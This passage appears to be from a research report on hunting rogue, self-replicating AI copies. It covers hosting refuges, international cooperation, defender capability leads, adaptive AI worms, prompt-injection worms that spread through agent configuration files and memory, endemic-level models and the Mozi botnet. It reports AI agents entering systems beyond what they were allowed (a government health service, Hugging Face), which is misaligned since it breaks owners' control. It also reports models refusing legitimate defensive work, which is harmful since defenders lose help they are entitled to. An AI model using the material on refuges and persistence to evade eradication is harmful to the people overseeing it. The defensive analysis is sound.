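| Stark Industries | May 20 | EU | New name after nine days; assets moved to other companies |
| Aeza | July 1 | US | Addresses began moving to another company's network after 19 days |
| Media Land | November 19 | US, UK, Australia | No clear public evidence of closure or relocation |

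Zservers, a Russian company, supplied servers to the ransomware group LockBit. ForkLog reports that it also had servers in the United States, Bulgaria, the Netherlands and Finland. Dutch police could therefore seize the machines in Amsterdam without Russia's help. Paul Foster of Britain's National Crime Agency (2025) described bulletproof hosting as a "safe haven" that "can appear resistant" to takedowns, but Zservers was much less resistant than it appeared. Criminals want fast, well-connected servers, which are often in countries whose police cooperate.

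According to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), the owners of Stark Industries learned of the coming sanctions about 12 days early, from Moldovan and EU media, and moved many of its internet addresses to a new Moldovan company. Recorded Future (2025) found that the business then renamed itself THE.Hosting and transferred assets to a company registered in the Netherlands. The new companies' registration records all led to the same email address, so researchers could follow the move. Governments that want to freeze a host's assets would do better to keep their plans secret, as police do before a takedown.

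Aeza also moved after it was sanctioned. The security firm Silent Push saw some of Aeza's address ranges begin moving on July 20 to the network of Hypercore, a British company. Gridinsoft's *Media Land Sanctioned* adds that Aeza appointed a new director and set up front companies in Serbia and Uzbekistan. The US and British governments sanctioned Hypercore on November 19, about four months after the move began. A rogue population that doubled monthly would have grown about 16-fold in that time.

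Media Land and its sister company had served criminals for ten years before the sanctions, according to the Australian Federal Police (2025). Media Land's customers included the ransomware groups LockBit, BlackSuit and Play (Paganini, 2025, *Coordinated sanctions hit Russian bulletproof hosting providers enabling top ransomware Ops*).

In these cases, the seizure took servers offline, while the sanctions mostly led to new names and new companies. Sanctions can still hurt a host, because each move costs it money and may drive away customers. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian et al., 2019) used records that Dutch police had seized from MaxiDed, an earlier bulletproof host, and found that its profit margins were very thin, so even slightly higher costs might have ruined it. But MaxiDed's servers came from hundreds of legitimate companies, so no single supplier could have shut it down.

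A rogue agent could store weights with a bulletproof host, but these companies mostly rent out ordinary servers without the GPUs a copy needs to run its own model.

### How much a refuge could host

AI computing capacity is concentrated in two countries. In 2025, the research institute Epoch AI catalogued the world's known AI supercomputers and found about 75% of their computing power in the United States and 15% in China. These shares are rough because the catalogue covered only 10–20% of the world total and companies don't disclose everything they own. In June 2025, The New York Times reported that Oxford University researchers had found large AI data centres in only 32 countries. American and Chinese companies ran more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations used for AI.

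In January 2026, Epoch AI put the world's total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, meaning the computing power of that many H100s. The table applies the 2025 shares to that figure and shows how many copies of Palisade's two-GPU model could run if they used all of the capacity.

| Location | Share | H100-equivalents | Maximum copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% | 11 million | 5.6 million |
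| China | 15% | 2.3 million | 1.1 million |
| All other countries | 10% | 1.5 million | 750,000 |
| One country with a small share | 0.1% | 15,000 | 7,500 |

Copies would have to compete with paying customers for these chips, so the real numbers would be far lower. Even so, a tenth of the capacity in a country with 0.1% of the total could support 750 copies. They would use about 1,500 GPUs and roughly two megawatts, which a single data centre can supply. A copy of a smaller model needs only a gaming graphics card, and almost every country has many of these.

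The United States and China matter most for how large a rogue AI population could grow and how capable its models could be. But a much smaller state could prevent eradication by sheltering a few hundred copies. Most small states import their AI chips, which gives exporting countries some influence over them. The United States has less leverage over China, which makes chips of its own. Nobody could force either country to carry out a large search on its own territory.

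### Reasons to help and reasons to refuse

A rogue agent is dangerous to the country where it runs. It can hack a local hospital as easily as a foreign one, and no government can hold it to a promise because nobody controls it. It also uses chips and electricity that local businesses could use. A government that understood this would want the copies gone, even if it disliked the country asking for help.

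The case of the hosting company Aeza suggests that a state that tolerates harmful activity may act once it causes harm within the state's own borders. Qurium's *Disinformation, Malware and Drugs* reports that Russian authorities arrested Aeza's leaders for hosting BlackSprut, an online drug market, after an undercover police officer in Moscow bought drugs. Foreign investigators had linked Aeza to malware and disinformation, but the reported charges concerned criminal organisation and illegal banking within Russia.

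Criminals have adapted to this kind of tolerance. Many ransomware programs check a computer's language settings and stop if they find Russian. A rogue population could likewise avoid victims in its host country, either because someone instructed it to or because the copies that did so survived longer. The government might then see it as a problem for its rivals. Tolerating it would be risky, since copies can change and a population that spares local hospitals this year may attack them next year. But the government might accept that uncertain future danger because the population is harming its rivals now.

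Small countries have a weaker financial reason to act. Suppose copies in one of them cause $100 million of damage a year, spread across the world's economies in proportion to their size, and a clean-up would cost $5 million. A host country with 0.5% of the world economy would lose only $500,000 a year, so it would save money by doing nothing. The United States, with about a quarter of the world economy, would lose around $25 million and could save money by paying for the clean-up. Payment could therefore persuade an indifferent government to act, but probably not one that values the harm to its rivals.

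A state might also refuse to cooperate because it wants the model. If a rogue population ran on weights stolen from a leading American developer, the host country could get a model it had been unable to buy or build. It might shut down the running copies but keep the weights in a government laboratory, from which the population could return.

Even a government that wanted to help might suspect that a takedown request was a cover for espionage. The sender would have to say where the copies were, which would reveal what it could see inside the country's networks. A removal tool supplied by a foreign agency could also install spyware. China publicly accused the US National Security Agency of hacking its national time service in October 2025, so it would have little reason to trust software from the US government. Defenders could publish the tool's source code and let local engineers build and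 run it, or send the request through a neutral country, but either would take time.

Cooperation can also end quickly when political relations worsen. In January 2022, Russia arrested members of the ransomware gang REvil at the request of the United States. That cooperation collapsed after Russia invaded Ukraine the following month.

### The US–China incident channel

In September 2026, the United States and China took a first step towards warning each other about AI incidents. On September 20, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials and kept chip export controls out of the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi then held a summit in Washington. According to statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments agreed to set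 up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange due by the end of November.

Neither statement obliges a government to remove an agent or let foreign investigators in. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Almost two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) reported that public documents still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

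The same article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. An incident in June 2026 shows how this could happen. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. Australia is an American ally, but if the system had belonged to a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing might reasonably have suspected that American intelligence was responsible.

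Earlier hotlines between the United States and China often failed when relations were bad. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* notes that calls went unanswered after the 1999 bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade and the 2001 collision between military aircraft near Hainan. A later military telephone link requires 48 hours' notice to arrange a call, during which a population that doubled daily would quadruple. The two countries also plan a memorandum on communication between their militaries in a crisis, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The memorandum could help if one side detected the other secretly deleting copies.

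Researchers have suggested ways to make such a channel more reliable. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (Godek and Elmgren) recommends regular meetings with a narrow scope, modelled partly on an existing agreement about military encounters at sea. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* (Gomez and Machado) argues that thresholds for raising an incident with other countries work only if it is clear who has the necessary data at each stage. For rogue agents, a threshold based on damage would be reached too late. Evidence that a copy was running in the other country would be a better trigger, even if the copy had harmed nobody.

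### The November agreements

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They still disagreed about how to govern AI. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports.

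The most specific commitment concerned war. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says the leaders agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how this would work. If both countries kept to it, each government would have less freedom to send autonomous agents against a rival, but would still have no duty to search for copies on its own territory. Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI chips. Bessent insisted that competition wouldn't affect the military agreement, but that competition could make Beijing less willing to share information about its data centres.

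The Paris Call, which France published on November 9, involves more countries, but not the two that matter most, the United States and China. Its six state signatories include France and Canada. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral also signed it and promised shutdown mechanisms. Signatories agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but the text sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and the French AI safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories say that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

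The promised alerts could help other countries start looking for an escaped agent sooner. The shutdown mechanisms wouldn't reach an open-weight copy on a server in a country that refused to cooperate.

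## AI-assisted hunting and the lead of frontier systems

Defenders who can't reach copies of a rogue AI in another country can still search their own machines more often and make them harder to break into. AI speeds up both jobs, and defenders usually have access to stronger AI than a rogue population would. Nobody has yet used AI to hunt such a population, so the evidence comes from contests between AI agents on test networks, comparisons of open-weight and closed models, and Hugging Face's defence against OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

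### The defenders' advantages

A rogue population that runs on open-weight models can use only what anyone can download, while defenders can also use the strongest closed models. The capability lead is how far the defenders' best AI systems are ahead of the models the rogue agents run on.

Defenders also have far more compute. A thousand copies of the larger Palisade model need 2,000 GPUs. A thousandth of the world's AI computing capacity at the start of 2026 would have let defenders run about seven agents of the same size for each copy. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) points out that a rogue AI might have to scrounge for machines and get past their defences. A defender's AI could have whole data centres set aside for it.

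The owner of a network can give a defending agent the administrator passwords, the activity records and a list of the programs that belong on each machine, none of which an intruder has at the start.

However, these advantages depend on the owners' cooperation. A company with its own security team can provide passwords and records within minutes, but the owner of a forgotten server may not answer for weeks.

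### How far open-weight models trail

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared open-weight models with publicly available closed models on an index of general ability. The best open-weight model on December 3, 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and a closed model had first reached its score 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, trailed by 177 days. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, so Kimi's was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its own general index in the first part of 2026.

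Open-weight models seem to be further behind in cybersecurity, the skill that matters most for breaking into machines and protecting them. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. The best open-weight model in October was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored 160, between OpenAI models from March (157) and April (162), according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The leading closed models scored 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

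The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far open-weight models trail the frontier in cyber capability by having models attack simulated networks and solve shorter security problems. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in AISI's July tests, significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the gap was broadly unchanged in December. Kimi's weights were released about five months after the closed model it matched.

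| Measured by | Date | Skill | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | Average of the best since January | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| AISI | December 2026 | Cybersecurity | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

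A six-month lead can matter a lot while models are improving quickly. In Palisade's tests, one Claude model installed a working copy in 6% of runs, and another released nine months later did so in 81%.

The lead is probably larger against copies on cheap hardware, which can't run the biggest open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match the leading models from up to a year earlier. AI companies also have unreleased models stronger than anything in the table, but most defenders can't use them.

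Some defenders can't use the best public models. Writing from the US nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) said in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that there was "little ability" to use the most powerful models for many important defence needs. They blamed a lack of computing infrastructure and slow procurement rules. If that is still true, a criminal who pays for a public model may have better AI than some of the government teams that would respond to an outbreak.

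A frontier model that escaped with its own weights would start level with the defenders' models, and might even be ahead of them. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents ran on an unreleased model, while Hugging Face's defenders used an open-weight one. The defenders' lead would grow as developers released better models, until open-weight models overtook the escaped one and its copies could switch to them. If the present lag holds, open-weight models would take roughly four to seven months to overtake it.

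Defenders would therefore have their smallest lead in the first weeks, when the population would also be smallest and easiest to eradicate. The size of the weights would help defenders, since few machines outside large data centres can run a leading model.

### The steps of a hunt

A hunt has five steps. AI can speed up each one, but every step also includes work that a better model doesn't make faster.

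| Step | Where AI helps | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Searching activity records, network traffic and GPU use for signs of a copy | Getting the records from whoever holds them |
| Confirm | Reading the files on a suspicious machine and working out what the program did | Asking the owner or customer who installed it |
| Disable | Writing and testing a removal tool for each version of the agent | Getting permission from the owner or a court |
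| Patch | Finding the flaw that let the copy in and writing a fix | Testing the fix and installing it everywhere |
| Check for return | Repeating the search every hour and looking for leftover passwords and files | Keeping access to the machine after the emergency |

Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded attack events to analyse in July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. At one minute per event, a person would need about 280 hours to read them all. AI agents can share the work and finish the same day.

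Faster detection and analysis can make a growing population shrink, but only if its copies replicate slowly enough. Suppose defenders take three days to notice a copy, one day to confirm what it is and four days to get the machine's owner to act. If each copy makes 0.15 new ones a day, the eight-day response time gives an R of 1.2. If AI cuts the first two steps by 90%, the response time falls to 4.4 days and R to 0.66. Even if detection and analysis were instant, the owner would still take four days to act, so a population whose copies replicate more often than once every four days would still grow.

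AI can also make it cheaper for a hosting company to check complaints. In the earlier example, a host spent $1,000 on checks for each rogue customer it found, then lost $1,350 in profit by removing that customer. If AI cut the cost of each check from $100 to $5, the host would spend only $50 on checks per rogue customer, but it would still lose the $1,350.

### Contests between AI attackers and defenders

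In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 contests between teams of AI agents on Hack The Box, a security training platform, to see whether AI was better at attacking or defending. In each 15-minute contest, two teams received identical vulnerable machines. Each team had one agent defending its own machine and another attacking its opponent's, all running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agent had full administrator access from the start, while the attacking agent had only its target's address.

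Across the 46 teams, the results depended heavily on what counted as a successful defence:

| Measure of success | Teams | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker breaks in | 13 | 28.3% |
| The defender patches at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| The defender patches a flaw and the service stays fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| The defender also keeps every intruder out | 7 | 15.2% |

Defenders did significantly better than attackers only when patching a single flaw was enough. In 14 of the 25 successful cases, the machine didn't stay fully available. Sometimes the patch broke the service, and sometimes the agent changed something outside its task, such as remote login settings. In another four cases, the service stayed up but an intruder got in, either before the patch or through a different flaw.

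Under both stricter definitions, attackers succeeded more often than defenders, but the difference was too small to be statistically significant. With only 46 results per side, the test could easily have missed a real advantage for either. Most attacks also achieved little. Twelve of the 23 contests ended in a draw, and only one team gained full control of its opponent's machine.

The damage to services matters for a campaign against rogue agents because most hacked machines belong to innocent owners. If a clean-up agent disrupted more than half the machines it repaired, few hospitals would allow it on their systems. Agents might do better if they had more than 15 minutes and could test each change on a spare machine.

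Later experiments gave the defenders larger networks and more time. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, sent AI attackers into the same test networks with and without an AI defender:

| Test network | Without a defender | With an AI defender |
|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | Attackers captured every target | None, against the best defence |
| 30 machines | Attackers captured every target | None, against the best defence |
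| Military intelligence exercise | Attackers took over all 16 machines | None |
| Simulated company | Attackers took over 11 of 13 machines | 45% fewer, at a third of the speed |

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also tested a smaller model that an organisation can run on its own computers. It attacked poorly but defended several of the networks as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. This suggests that a defender with passwords and time to prepare can sometimes manage without the strongest model. On the company network, the small model detected the intruder ten times faster than Opus but still failed. It left the passwords unchanged and locked itself out, and the attackers took over 11 of the 13 machines, as many as they had with no defender.

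Alias Robotics, a company that develops AI for cybersecurity, led both studies and supplied the software that ran the agents, so it has an interest in showing that AI defenders work. The defenders knew which network to protect and had full permission to change it. Neither study tested whether AI can find a rogue AI copy running quietly on a stranger's server.

### Worms that adapt to each machine

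Earlier computer worms, such as WannaCry in 2017, came with a fixed set of attacks, so owners could stop them by patching the few flaws those attacks used. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) reports tests of a worm that uses an open-weight model to work out a new attack for each machine it targets.

The researchers released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines. It spread to an average of 20.4 machines, or 61.8% of the network, and the longest chain of copies had seven generations. Growing from one machine to about 21 in a week means doubling roughly every day and a half. The worm also read security notices during the runs, which let it exploit three flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended.

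When a patch closes one flaw, the worm can look for another. Suppose a machine has three flaws and its owner has a 70% chance of fixing each one in time. A worm that depends on one flaw fails on 70% of such machines. A worm that can use any of the three fails only where the owner has fixed them all, which is about 34% of machines if the chances are independent. If each copy would otherwise make three others, patching would reduce R to 0.9 for the worm limited to one flaw, but only to about 2 for the adaptive worm.

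Guan and colleagues tested the worm on one small network, where every target was close by, and they put common flaws on the machines, so there was usually a way in. But they deliberately left out anything that would help the worm hide, which a criminal might include. The doubling time is therefore a poor guide to how fast such a worm would spread across the internet.

Some defences work whichever flaw the worm exploits. Owners can divide a network so that each infected machine can reach only a few others. They can also watch for unexpected GPU use, because the worm needs machines that can run its model. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting the worm to find and fix flaws, so that owners could test their own networks before an intruder does.

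### When patching falls behind

AI has become good at finding software flaws cheaply. In the 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI systems searched 54 million lines of code. They found 86% of the flaws the organisers had planted and 18 real ones that nobody had known about, at about $152 per task (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026, *Certifying Ghosts*).

AISI describes the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones as preparation time for defenders. Defenders can use a new closed model to find and fix flaws before a model that anyone can download can find them. A lead of six months would protect owners who install each fix within a month well, but it wouldn't help those who take a year, and many schools, hospitals and water systems take even longer.

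Maintainers are already fixing flaws more slowly than AI finds them. Anthropic's Glasswing project uses AI to look for flaws in important software and keeps a public ledger of them. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). That means maintainers had fixed about 4%, though some of the reports may have been recent and some fixes may not yet have been listed in the ledger.

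*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical flaws in October 2026 that people in the industry called "Black October". The Wall Street Journal reported that the wave had strained the specialists who respond to attacks. Lambert thinks the strain could be a sign the system is working, because more people and money are going into repairs. He expects the number of newly disclosed flaws to level off eventually, but not soon. Until it does, a rogue population would have plenty of known flaws to choose from.

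A fix can even help an attacker, because comparing the old and new versions of a program shows where the flaw was. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 studied fixes to the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. It built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. A copy that saves $150 a day, as in the earlier examples, could pay for one such attack in a week. Software companies can reduce this risk by delivering a fix to users as soon as they publish its code.

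Attackers had become much faster before AI agents could do this kind of work, so AI can't explain most of the speedup. In a study of 3,549 flaws with known attacks, cited by Mayoral-Vilches, the median time between a flaw becoming public and the first attack on it fell from 771 days in 2018 to 68 in 2021, about five in 2023 and zero in 2025. The study leaves out the many flaws that nobody ever attacks, so the typical flaw is less urgent than these figures suggest.

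Patching also does nothing about copies that are already inside. Someone still has to remove them and change every password they could have read.

### When AI models refuse to help defenders

Hugging Face's security team first tried to analyse the July attack with leading commercial models. The Record reports that the models' safety filters blocked the work because the records contained attack code and commands. The team then turned to an open-weight model on its own servers, identified as GLM-5.2 in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. As a result, the defenders lost the months of lead that frontier models were supposed to give them during a real intrusion.

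*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI models refuse to help with legitimate cyber defence. It examined 2,390 legitimate requests that students made while defending live systems in a national US competition. The models refused 12.2% of them overall. They refused 43.8% of requests for help making a system more secure and 34.3% of requests about analysing malicious software.

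Telling the models that the work was authorised made refusals more likely. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned permission and 11.6% of the others. Part of this gap may exist because students mentioned permission mainly when a request looked suspicious. But when the researchers removed the mention and kept the task the same, the refusal rate still fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

The models were from 2024, and newer ones may be better at recognising defensive work. Refusals could still be a bigger problem for a defending agent than for a student, who can rephrase a request. Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent might fail without telling anyone and leave the machine exposed. Rogue agents don't have this problem, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away.

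After the July attack, OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its models without the restrictive filters. Similar arrangements would help other defenders most if they were in place before an emergency. The defenders who most need such access may be the hardest to reach, because a small hosting company is less likely than Hugging Face to know whom to ask. AI companies also have to check each applicant carefully, or a rogue agent could pose as a security firm and get an unfiltered model.

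Open-weight models give defenders a fallback that no company can withdraw, and let them keep private records on their own computers. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told The Next Web that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI called that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. The July attack supports Delangue's view for a company with a skilled security team. Papadatos's objection is stronger for rogue populations, which could avoid such companies and spread through slower organisations.

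### Hunter/killer AI and digital vermin

Vermeer considers two hypothetical AI tools that would enter infected machines. They are meant for an emergency in which an AI has spread around the world and threatens human survival or the US government. He also examines even more drastic options, such as shutting down the internet.

"Hunter/killer AI" would spread from machine to machine, look for the rogue AI and delete it. To work, it would have to break into computers and stay there, defeat an opponent that adapts, and remain under human control. Vermeer doubts that it could do the last two together. If it has to wait for human approval, it may be too slow to catch a rogue AI that doesn't, but if it has as much freedom as its target, it might be just as hard to stop. He suggests that the defenders' much larger supply of compute might make up for the restrictions of human control.

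"Digital vermin" are programs that would copy themselves onto the same machines as the rogue AI and use up the computing power it needs, without removing it. They would also deprive the machines' owners of that computing power, and they would have no effect on a dormant copy. Vermeer would ideally build in a kill switch to remove the vermin afterwards, but he notes that the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first.

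If a hunter escaped its operators' control, defenders would face a second rogue population, built on their best model and designed to break into computers. Even a simple hunter can do harm. In 2003, the Welchia worm deleted another worm, Blaster, and installed Microsoft's patch for the flaw both had used, but its search for more machines overloaded many networks. Welchia followed fixed instructions, including an expiry date, but a hunter that rewrites itself might remove such a limit.

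Defenders could avoid most of this danger with a hunter that never copies itself. It would run in its operator's data centre and connect to each machine with the owner's permission, and the operator could stop it by switching off the model. But it couldn't follow rogue copies into networks where nobody had let it in. Defenders would be tempted to give it more freedom in those networks, but mistakes there would be the hardest to detect and correct.

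Vermeer concludes that AI tools seem more likely to work than the other options he examined, though they remain highly speculative. Since his assessment in November 2025, AI agents have become much better at breaking into computers. This makes the hunter's first requirement easier to meet but does little for the requirement of control.

### Own systems and other people's machines

Defenders have a good chance of staying ahead on their own systems. They would lose much of that advantage if rogue AIs matched the capability of their models, either because a frontier model escaped or because open-weight models caught up. Slow patching would also reduce the advantage, because almost any model could exploit a flaw that stays open for a year. System owners can improve their position without waiting for better AI by installing fixes automatically, dividing their networks and arranging access to unfiltered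 models in advance.

Finding agents that hide in other people's systems depends more on who shares records and allows searches than on frontier systems' lead in capability. Even a very strong model would detect little unusual about a copy that does ordinary freelance work on a rented GPU, and most of the evidence is in records that belong to hosts, payment companies and victims.

Suppose defenders may search the networks that hold 60% of a population, and their AI finds 95% of the copies there. They miss 43% of the population. The table shows how much they would gain from a better model and from wider access:

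| Share of copies in networks open to a search | Share of those that AI finds | Copies missed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 95% | 43% |
| 60% | 99.9% | 40% |
| 90% | 95% | 14.5% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 10% |

The near-perfect model finds another 3% of the population, while the wider access finds another 28.5%. A better model would help more if the copies were good at hiding. If AI found only 30% of the copies in the networks it searched, defenders with access to 60% of the population would miss 82% of all copies, and doubling the detection rate would cut that to 64%. Even a perfect model would miss the 40% in networks it wasn't allowed to search.

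## Eradication, suppression and the point of permanence

If a search misses even a few copies of a rogue AI, the population can grow back, and the last copies can take far longer to remove than the first. Nobody has observed this in a rogue AI population, so the evidence comes from simple models, simulations of malicious instructions spreading between AI agents, and two botnets that persisted after their operators no longer controlled them.

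### The endemic level

The growth equation used so far lets a population grow without limit. Epidemiologists add a limit with the SIS (susceptible–infected–susceptible) model, in which a patient who recovers can catch the disease again. A hacked server can also be reinfected if its owner deletes the AI copy but doesn't fix the flaw it came in through.

Let N now stand for the number of machines that could host a copy, and I for the number that do. A copy can spread only to free machines, which make up a share 1 − I/N of the total, so

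dI/dt = bI(1 − I/N) − dI

The population is steady when b(1 − I/N) equals d. Since R = b/d, the endemic level is

I* = N(1 − 1/R)

where R is the reproduction number while nearly all the machines are still free. The table shows the result for 10,000 suitable machines and one new copy per copy every ten days (b = 0.1).

| Removal rate d, per day | R | Endemic level | Removals per day |
|---|---|---|---|
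| 0.02 | 5 | 8,000 | 160 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 5,000 | 250 |
| 0.08 | 1.25 | 2,000 | 160 |
| 0.095 | 1.05 | 500 | 48 |
| 0.099 | 1.01 | 100 | 10 |
| Above 0.1 | Below 1 | 0 | 0 |

Early efforts achieve little. If defenders raise the removal rate from 2% to 5% of copies a day, the population falls only from 8,000 to 5,000, and they have to remove more copies each day than before. The daily workload peaks when copies occupy half the machines, then falls because fewer copies are left to remove. Holding the population at 100 takes only ten removals a day, but defenders have to find and shut down each copy within about ten days on average.

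*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used the SIS model to project how far an attack could spread among users of OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running AI agents. The attack spreads malicious instructions rather than copies of a model. A message persuades an agent to write the instructions into its own configuration file, which it reads each time it starts. Following those instructions, the agent then tries to pass them on to other agents. The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 laboratory trials, with rates ranging from 40% against Kimi-K2.5 to 84% against Minimax-M2.5.

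The projection covers 40,000 agents that each interact with five others per cycle. If operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, 95–97% of all agents stay infected, depending on the model. If they clean half, 37–58% stay infected.

Stopping the spread would take far more, even among agents running Kimi-K2.5, the least susceptible model. An infected agent reaches five others each cycle and infects 40% of them, so one infection becomes three. Operators would have to clean about 67% of infected agents per cycle to keep the number steady. For Minimax-M2.5, the figure is 81%.

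Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these percentages probably overstate the danger outside the laboratory, because people may notice strange requests and many agents don't run on default settings. The percentages also don't apply to rogue copies, which need far more from each machine than a few lines of text do. The same trials suggest that running agents' tools in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that discards changes afterwards, works better than frequent cleaning. When the researchers did this, the instructions never reached the real configuration file and no attack succeeded. None of the 82 public configuration files they analysed had the sandbox switched on.

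### A botnet that outlived its kill switch

Mozi is a botnet of routers, video recorders and other small devices. In late 2023, somebody sent its devices an update that removed the malware, and many observers considered the botnet dead. *MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, monitored the botnet during 2025 and found about 12,500 infected devices a day. Earlier studies had counted 10,000–20,000 in 2019 and about 17,000 in 2022.

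The Mozi botnet stayed roughly the same size even though half its infections lasted less than 10.5 hours. The mean infection lasted about two days, so several thousand new infections a day must have replaced the ones that ended. The researchers saw no new versions of the malware and no new commands, which suggests that no one is running the botnet. Each infected device stores the malware and passes it on by itself.

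Fast removal therefore doesn't end an outbreak if the machines can be reinfected. The supply of vulnerable machines can also grow. In September 2025, Mozi infections at one Pakistani internet provider rose from four to 1,014, although the newest flaw Mozi exploits dates from 2022. Mohammed and colleagues think that old or unsupported devices had joined the network.

It would be harder for a rogue AI population to persist at such a level. Mozi fits on a cheap router that its owner may never check, while an AI copy with its own model needs a GPU, which costs more to run and is more likely to get its owner's attention. Mozi's history is a better guide to small programs that call a model running elsewhere than to copies that carry their own.

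### Removing the biggest spreaders first

The endemic formula assumes that all copies are equally good at spreading, but a few may do most of the spreading. Defenders could then achieve more by targeting those copies. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested how malicious instructions spread among personal AI assistants that never communicate directly. An assistant reads a poisoned document, stores the instructions in its memory and later writes them into a new document, which another person's assistant reads.

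In 12 simulations with 30 assistants each, assistants infected early on went on to infect an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others. The 20% of infected assistants that spread the infection most caused 69% of transmissions, while 53% infected nobody. If defenders could stop that top 20% before they infected anyone, an average of 2.1 would fall to about 0.65. Stopping a random 20% would only reduce it to about 1.7.

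Real defenders would gain less, because some of the biggest spreaders infected many others by chance, and nobody could have identified them in advance. Even if all the assistants were equally infectious and each infected one other on average, chance alone would make the top fifth responsible for about half of transmissions. But some of the difference was predictable. Each of the three largest spreaders was the assistant whose documents had the most readers in its simulation, so the study recommends screening widely shared documents first.

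Mozi also has central members. Only 83 devices, 0.02% of the network, stayed active throughout the measurements, and 71% of the other devices had them in their contact lists. Mohammed and colleagues suggest removing such devices to break up the network. Doing so could stop an operator from sending new commands, but the remaining devices would still hold the malware and could keep infecting others.

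For rogue AI copies, the equivalent targets might be a copy with a large wallet, a stolen administrator account that opens many servers, or a file store from which new copies download their software. To find these targets, defenders would have to trace how copies are related, so wiping a machine before saving its records could hurt the wider effort more than removing one copy helps it.

### When chance ends an outbreak

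A small population can die out even when R is above 1, because all its copies may happen to be removed before they replicate. Let q be the chance that a single copy's line eventually ends. The next event is either the copy's removal, with probability d/(b + d), or the creation of a second copy, with probability b/(b + d). In the second case, both lines have to end, which has probability q². So

q = d/(b + d) + q² × b/(b + d)

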